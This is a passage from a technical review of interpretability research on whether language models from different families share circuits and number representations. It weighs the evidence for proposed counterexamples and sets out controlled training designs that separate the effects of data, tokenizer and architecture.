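The result is suggestive, but the models within each family also share training data and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. A stronger test would include two families known to use the same algorithm, or two models from one family known to use different ones. The handwritten transformers avoid this problem but are much simpler than language models. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small, also had higher congruity than the others, and Sun and Toneva don't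 know why.

The method also still requires circuit discovery, because researchers must know which components they can safely alter. If they miss a backup head, altering it may change the computation the method is supposed to preserve.

Whether two models share a circuit may also depend on how detailed the interpretation is. Tigges and colleagues found the same broad steps in Pythia that researchers had described in GPT-2 Small. Two models could have low congruity and still share these steps, carrying them out differently.

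### Which counterexamples hold up

None of the proposed counterexamples has passed all of these checks.

| Proposed difference | Evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 recalls facts through early attention | Two kinds of intervention, several model sizes | A third intervention points to MLP blocks |
| Pythia 1B needs previous-token heads for Mary and John | A drop of 82 points, absent in OLMo and OLMoE | One training run per model, one sentence pattern |
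| Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE compare numbers differently | Very different losses of accuracy | The heads affect the score gap elsewhere too; MLP blocks not tested |
| OLMoE continues sequences without successor heads | Disabling the candidates had little effect | The selection may have missed the relevant heads |
| GPT-2 and Pythia solve Mary and John differently | Congruity of 0.13, separate circuit studies | Shared data and tokenizers within each family |

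Factual recall in Qwen is the strongest case for a difference between families because the pattern recurs across model sizes. So far, the evidence suggests that early attention plays a larger role in Qwen than in most of the other models tested. It doesn't show that Qwen can do without its early MLP blocks or that it follows a different algorithm. A second discovery method, more varied prompts, and a measurement of congruity between Qwen and Llama on the same facts would help settle these questions.

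The previous-token result shows that three particular models differ greatly in what they depend on. To attribute this difference to model family, researchers would need more seeds, and would first have to explain why GPT-2 Small unexpectedly failed. The number-comparison result shows that the models differ in how easily they stop giving the right answer when certain heads are disabled, but not whether they compare numbers differently. The evidence on successor heads is weaker still, because the experiment may not have disabled the right heads.

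One valid counterexample refutes a claim about all models. If a single Qwen model recalls facts mainly through early attention, then it is false that all transformers recall facts mainly through early MLP layers, although most transformers still might.

Testing a claim about most models means counting them, so the result depends on which models a study includes. If each model in the study by Choe and colleagues follows the usual pattern of its ancestors, nine models use early MLP layers and eight do not. Adding two more distilled Qwen models would reverse that majority without providing independent evidence. Counted by ancestry, early MLP layers lead by three to one, but even if the four ancestries were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share that use early MLP layers would run from 19% to 99%.

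## Suites that separate the effects of data, architecture and size

Even if Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 recall facts differently, comparing them can't show why, because the two families differ in training data, tokenizer, architecture and training procedure. To find the cause, researchers have to train models themselves and change one of these at a time. Experiments of this kind on how models represent numbers also show that whether a feature counts as universal can depend on which of its properties researchers test.

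### Two families and one difference

Suppose a feature scores 20 points higher in family B than in family A. If the effects of data, tokenizer and design simply add up, then

$$\Delta_{\text{data}} + \Delta_{\text{tokenizer}} + \Delta_{\text{design}} = 20.$$

The comparison gives one number for three unknowns. The data could account for all 20 points, or it could add 50 while the tokenizer takes away 30. Effects that a comparison can't separate are called *confounded*.

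Finding no difference between two model families is just as hard to interpret, since the effects of data, architecture and size might cancel out. The families might also match because they share a cause. For example, if both learned a feature from the same web pages, the feature would look independent of the training data when it isn't.

Testing more sizes of each family doesn't separate the effects of the family's components, because every model in family A has A's data and tokenizer. Testing more families helps only if these components vary independently, and in practice many components change together over time. For example, newer families need less compute to reach a given benchmark score, which might be due to better architectures, but developers have also increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Validity Threats for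 Foundation Model Research*). A comparison of internal features in old and new models has the same problem.

### Two properties of number features

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. The Llama 3 tokenizer has a single token for each of them, and a model stores an initial vector, or *embedding*, for each token. If $x_n$ is the embedding of the number $n$, its Fourier transform over $N$ numbers is

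$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\,e^{-2\pi i\nu n}.$$

If $\|F_{1/10}\|^2$ is much larger than the values at neighbouring frequencies, there is a *spike* at period 10, which means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers.

The other property is whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding. For division by 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

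Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every released model examined. These included transformers such as GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. The same spikes appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

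A spike can be obvious even when a probe can't read the remainder, because the spike combines evidence from all the numbers, while the probe has to classify each one separately. For example, suppose one entry of the embedding contains a wave of height 0.2 that repeats every ten numbers, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the power at period 10 is about 11 times that at neighbouring periods. But the best possible guess of the last digit from this entry would be right less than 12% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

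Fu and colleagues prove that any amount of power at a period is compatible with a linear classifier that does almost no better than chance. What matters is the ratio

$$\max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v},$$

where $S_B$ measures the spread between the average embeddings of the remainder groups and $S_W$ measures the spread within the groups. The Fourier power determines the total of $S_B$ but doesn't determine $S_W$.

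### Changing the architecture

Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch to find out when the remainder becomes readable. All the models used the Llama 3 tokenizer and were trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text, and most had about 300 million parameters. Fu and colleagues also varied the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. The table gives the probe's score for the last digit.

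| Model | Trained with AdamW | Trained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2, a recurrent model | 80.1 | 76.7 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | About 0 | – |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 | – |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its ratio of between-group to within-group spread was about a hundred times smaller.

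Models with different architectures can differ in several ways at once. The LSTM lacked normalisation and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and it had fewer parameters than the other models. Adding residual connections alone raised its score from chance to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for telling odd numbers from even ones, so much of its failure came from lacking them. Recurrence in general can't be the cause, because the other two recurrent models did well.

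Each score is the average of 30 probe fits, apparently on one trained model per condition. Muon's 3.4-point disadvantage in Mamba-2 could therefore come from chance variation between training runs.

### Changing the training signal

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and Muon fixed and removed different kinds of information about numbers.

| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
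| At most eight numbers can interact in a passage | 77.2 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| The model reads only two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Number sequences come from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number is a random draw | About 0 |

The random draws preserved how often each number occurs but removed its relation to the words and numbers around it. The spikes remained after this change and all the others, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce them. Whether a number's remainder is readable depends on context, and several kinds of context contribute. The score is still 45 when the model can relate a number only to words, and 28.8 when it can relate it only to other numbers.

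Whether number features are universal therefore depends on which property is measured. Every architecture trained on ordinary text showed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but these spikes are weak evidence of what a model has learned. A remainder that can be read from the model is better evidence of learning, but it isn't universal, because the plain LSTM lacks it.

#### Tokenizers and number systems

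Even the spikes can be absent when models learn only arithmetic. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition problems with up to six digits, using two tokenizers. The models developed both readable remainders and spikes at 2, 5 and 10 when tokens held up to three digits, but neither when most numbers were single tokens.

Their explanation is that splitting a sum into three-digit tokens forces the model to calculate remainders. If the last three digits of the two numbers are 700 and 600, the model must output 300 and carry 1, so each output token is a sum modulo 1,000. The model doesn't need to do this when the whole sum fits in one token. This explanation is plausible, although a tokenizer with far more number tokens also gives the model fewer examples of each.

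The periods depend on the number system too. Models that learned addition in base 15 had readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Released language models may therefore agree on the periods because people write in decimal.

#### What released models would have shown

Fu and colleagues also applied the probe to eight released models. The table lists scores for seven of them on the remainders after division by 10, 3 and 7.

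| Model | Parameters | 10 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.4 | −10.4 | −12.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 99.9 | 73.7 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

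Someone who tested only these models would have concluded that a readable last digit is universal, because the suite has no plain LSTM and so couldn't contain the counterexample.

The scores for 3 and 7 show confounding. Within the Llama models, the score for 3 rises with size, but Mamba-2.8B beats the much larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. Only DeepSeek-V3 does well on 7. It is by far the largest model, but it also uses a mixture-of-experts architecture and has its own training data, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

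### Shared data and shared tasks

Controlled experiments can also test why whole representation spaces become similar. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common from 0 to 100%. CKA generally rose with the overlap for image classifiers and small language models, with a few exceptions in an image-generating model.

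To separate the effect of the task from that of the data, researchers made a set of pictures that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. Two models received the same pictures, but the labels could differ. One model might learn to name only the shape and the other only the digit, or both might learn to name all three attributes. CKA rose as the labels became more alike.

This supports the idea behind the Platonic hypothesis, that models become alike because they perform the same tasks. However, the labels also became more detailed as the overlap grew, from 8 and 10 classes with no overlap to 800 with full overlap. Finer distinctions alone could make representations more similar. Comparing pairs of models that are each trained to label two attributes, with either one or both in common, would avoid most of this problem.

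Li and colleagues also used mutual information to measure how closely CKA tracked each kind of overlap. It was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures don't establish that tasks matter more than data, because the task experiment used one architecture and one dataset, while the data figure averages over several. The results also don't measure the effect of architecture, since both models in a pair always had the same one.

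### Three architectures on the same text

Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia with Mamba kept the training corpus fixed, but it used existing models and only one Mamba. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, built a better-controlled suite called Parc. They trained transformers with Pythia's design, Mamba models and RWKV models, with six seeds for each architecture and 130 to 169 million parameters per model. For a given seed, all three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order with the same tokenizer. Each run has 73 checkpoints.

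From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two models in the suite assigned to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. This correlation measures behaviour, and models can make similar predictions with different mechanisms. The suite is public, so interpretability researchers could use it to test whether a feature recurs across both seeds and architectures.

Parc can isolate the effect of architecture but not that of data. Michaelov and colleagues also compared Parc's transformers with the original Pythia models, which were trained on a different corpus with a different tokenizer and larger batches. Any difference between the two sets of models could therefore come from the corpus, the tokenizer or the batch size.

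### What an extension to other models requires

König and colleagues define a causal effect for one particular training recipe. If $\psi$ is the recipe, $a$ a change to it and $y$ the outcome, the effect is

$$\tau(a,y;\psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a)\mid\psi]-\mathbb{E}[y(\text{no change})\mid\psi].$$

The outcome can be any property of the model, including the strength of a feature. To extend a result from a small model's recipe $\psi'$ to a larger model's recipe $\psi$, researchers have to assume that $\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a,y;\psi')$. They can't test this assumption with small models alone, so somebody has to run at least one larger experiment.

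When a study pools several model families, the average effect may not apply to any of them. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, switching from AdamW to Muon raised the score for the last digit by an average of 6.0 points across three architectures, but the individual effects were 13.3, 8.1 and −3.4 points.

Before researchers claim that a result generalises, Joshi and colleagues ask them to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions that would measure it, and which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. They also ask researchers to say when the result should carry over to a new setting, given how that setting differs from the original. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take roughly half the claims to be stronger than the evidence allows.

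By this standard, the claim that language models represent numbers alike is too vague to test, since it could refer to the spikes or to the remainders. Successfully probing for the remainder also doesn't show that the model uses it. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text learned addition faster than one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. But the random draws also removed everything else the model could have learned about numbers from context, so the faster learning may not have been due to the readable remainder.

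### A design with 24 models

A suite can separate architecture, corpus and tokenizer if it contains every combination of them. Two of each give eight combinations, and three seeds per combination make 24 models. Suppose that the average scores for some feature are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Architecture and corpus | Tokenizer 1 | Tokenizer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, corpus 1 | 80 | 76 |
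| Transformer, corpus 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Mamba, corpus 1 | 78 | 74 |
| Mamba, corpus 2 | 70 | 66 |

A *main effect* is the difference in average score between the 12 models with one option and the 12 with the other. Switching from corpus 1 to corpus 2 lowers the average score by 19 points, switching tokenizers lowers it by 4, and switching from the transformer to Mamba raises it by 9.

An *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Here, the transformer scores 30 points lower on corpus 2 than on corpus 1, while Mamba scores only 8 points lower, a difference of 22. The main effect of architecture is misleading because Mamba scores 2 points below the transformer on corpus 1 but 20 points above it on corpus 2.

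The design can estimate all three main effects, the three interactions between pairs of factors, and the one interaction among all three. The variation among seeds shows how precise the estimates are. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors are

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}}\approx 0.41\,\sigma \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{6}}\approx 0.82\,\sigma$$

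for a main effect and for a difference such as the 22 points. With $\sigma = 5$, the 95% margins are about 4.3 and 8.7 points. The effect of the corpus and its interaction with architecture would be clear, but the 4-point effect of the tokenizer could be chance.

Two released families might correspond to opposite corners of the table, with scores of 80 and 66. The 14-point difference does not equal any of the main effects.

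Leaving out combinations to save compute can also mislead. Suppose the researchers trained only four models: the transformer on corpus 1 with tokenizer 1 and on corpus 2 with tokenizer 2, and Mamba on corpus 1 with tokenizer 2 and on corpus 2 with tokenizer 1. The estimated effect of the tokenizer would be −15 instead of −4, because these four models can't separate the tokenizer's effect from the interaction between architecture and corpus.

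When a suite crosses corpora with tokenizers, researchers have to decide whether to train the models on equal numbers of tokens or equal amounts of text, because a tokenizer built for one corpus will usually split the other into more tokens. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) uses a similar but smaller grid, with two corpora, several amounts of data and three seeds for each combination. Each corpus has its own vocabulary and learning rate, so the grid can isolate the effect of the amount of data but not the effect of the corpus. The paper also reserves a separate set of seeds for a blind replication, which other suites could copy.

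Three seeds may not be enough to distinguish the effects of architecture from noise. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, noise made most differences in benchmark scores between architectures statistically insignificant. Internal features may be more or less stable than these scores. Extra seeds also can't show the effect of training on a third corpus.

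#### A released family as the final test

The 24 models would all be small, so the last step is to test the conclusion on a larger family that played no part in reaching it:

1. Choose a released family with no known shared lineage with the models that suggested the finding.
2. Write down the predicted result, the measure and the threshold for success before examining the family.
3. Run the test once and report the result either way.

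If the prediction fails, the claim doesn't extend to that family, but the researchers won't be able to tell why because of confounding. They can then add a suspected cause, such as model size, to the controlled grid. A second size would double the grid to 48 models.

If the prediction succeeds, the finding has held when size, data and tokenizer all changed together. One success is still weak evidence about model families in general, because by the calculation for perfect results, up to 95% of families could lack the feature at 95% confidence. The evidence is stronger than that figure suggests if the controlled experiments explain why the feature forms and the prediction could easily have failed.

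### Control or scale

Researchers can currently control only small models. Parc's models have at most 169 million parameters, and those in *Natural Ungrokking* have 11.5 million, so a mechanism that appears only in larger models can't show up in either suite.

Controlled comparisons now include larger models, however. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair has an added component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, and both train on identical batches of data. The largest are about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which interpretability researchers often study. But each pair isolates the effect of only one component, and training a full grid of 24 models at that size would cost far more.

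*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) saves compute by running several experiments on the training data inside one training run. König and colleagues warn that the experiments can interfere with each other, because they all change the same weights. The method can't compare architectures or tokenizers, since a run normally has only one of each, and it still produces only one model instance.

| Suite | What varies | What stays confounded or untested | Strongest claim supported |
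|---|---|---|---|
| Seed replicates | Initial parameters, often data order | Every other part of the recipe is untested | How often the finding recurs under this recipe |
| Size ladder | Size | Size with learning rate and shape | It recurs across these sizes of one recipe |
| Matched architectures | Architecture | The components within each architecture | Whether architecture matters for this corpus and tokenizer |
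| Altered training data | One kind of information | Other architectures are untested | Whether the finding needs that information in this architecture |
| Full grid of 24 models | Architecture, corpus, tokenizer and seed | Larger sizes and other corpora are untested | Which factors matter, and whether they interact, in small models |
| Released families | Nearly everything | Data, tokenizer, design and training procedure | It recurs in these families, for unknown reasons |
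| Full grid plus a held-out family | As in the grid, plus one large family | The cause of any failure in the large family | A cause in small models and a successful prediction for one large family |

### If software could analyse every model

Controlled suites also face the objection that automated tools will soon analyse any new model directly. Trott replies that comparing models requires common terms, and that a theory of generalisation is a sign of progress in understanding models, as well as a way to save work, because it explains what makes two models similar or different.

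The objection holds when a developer needs to know about one finished model and the tools work on that model. But trusting the tools on a new model assumes that they work on models in general. Methods for finding circuits don't yet justify much confidence in that assumption, since they can disagree even about a single model.

Automation also doesn't remove confounding. Analysing a thousand released models would show which features occur with which designs, but if data and design always change together, analysing more models wouldn't separate their effects. A developer choosing a tokenizer or corpus needs to know what each choice would do before there is a model to analyse. Finding that out still requires controlled training, and Trott calls for more open models trained this way.

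Automated tools would make controlled suites more useful, because analysing 24 models by hand is slow. Trott proposes, as a marker of progress, a classification of models that predicts which pairs will share a mechanism and in what respects. Automated tools could also help researchers develop this classification and then check its predictions against each new release.
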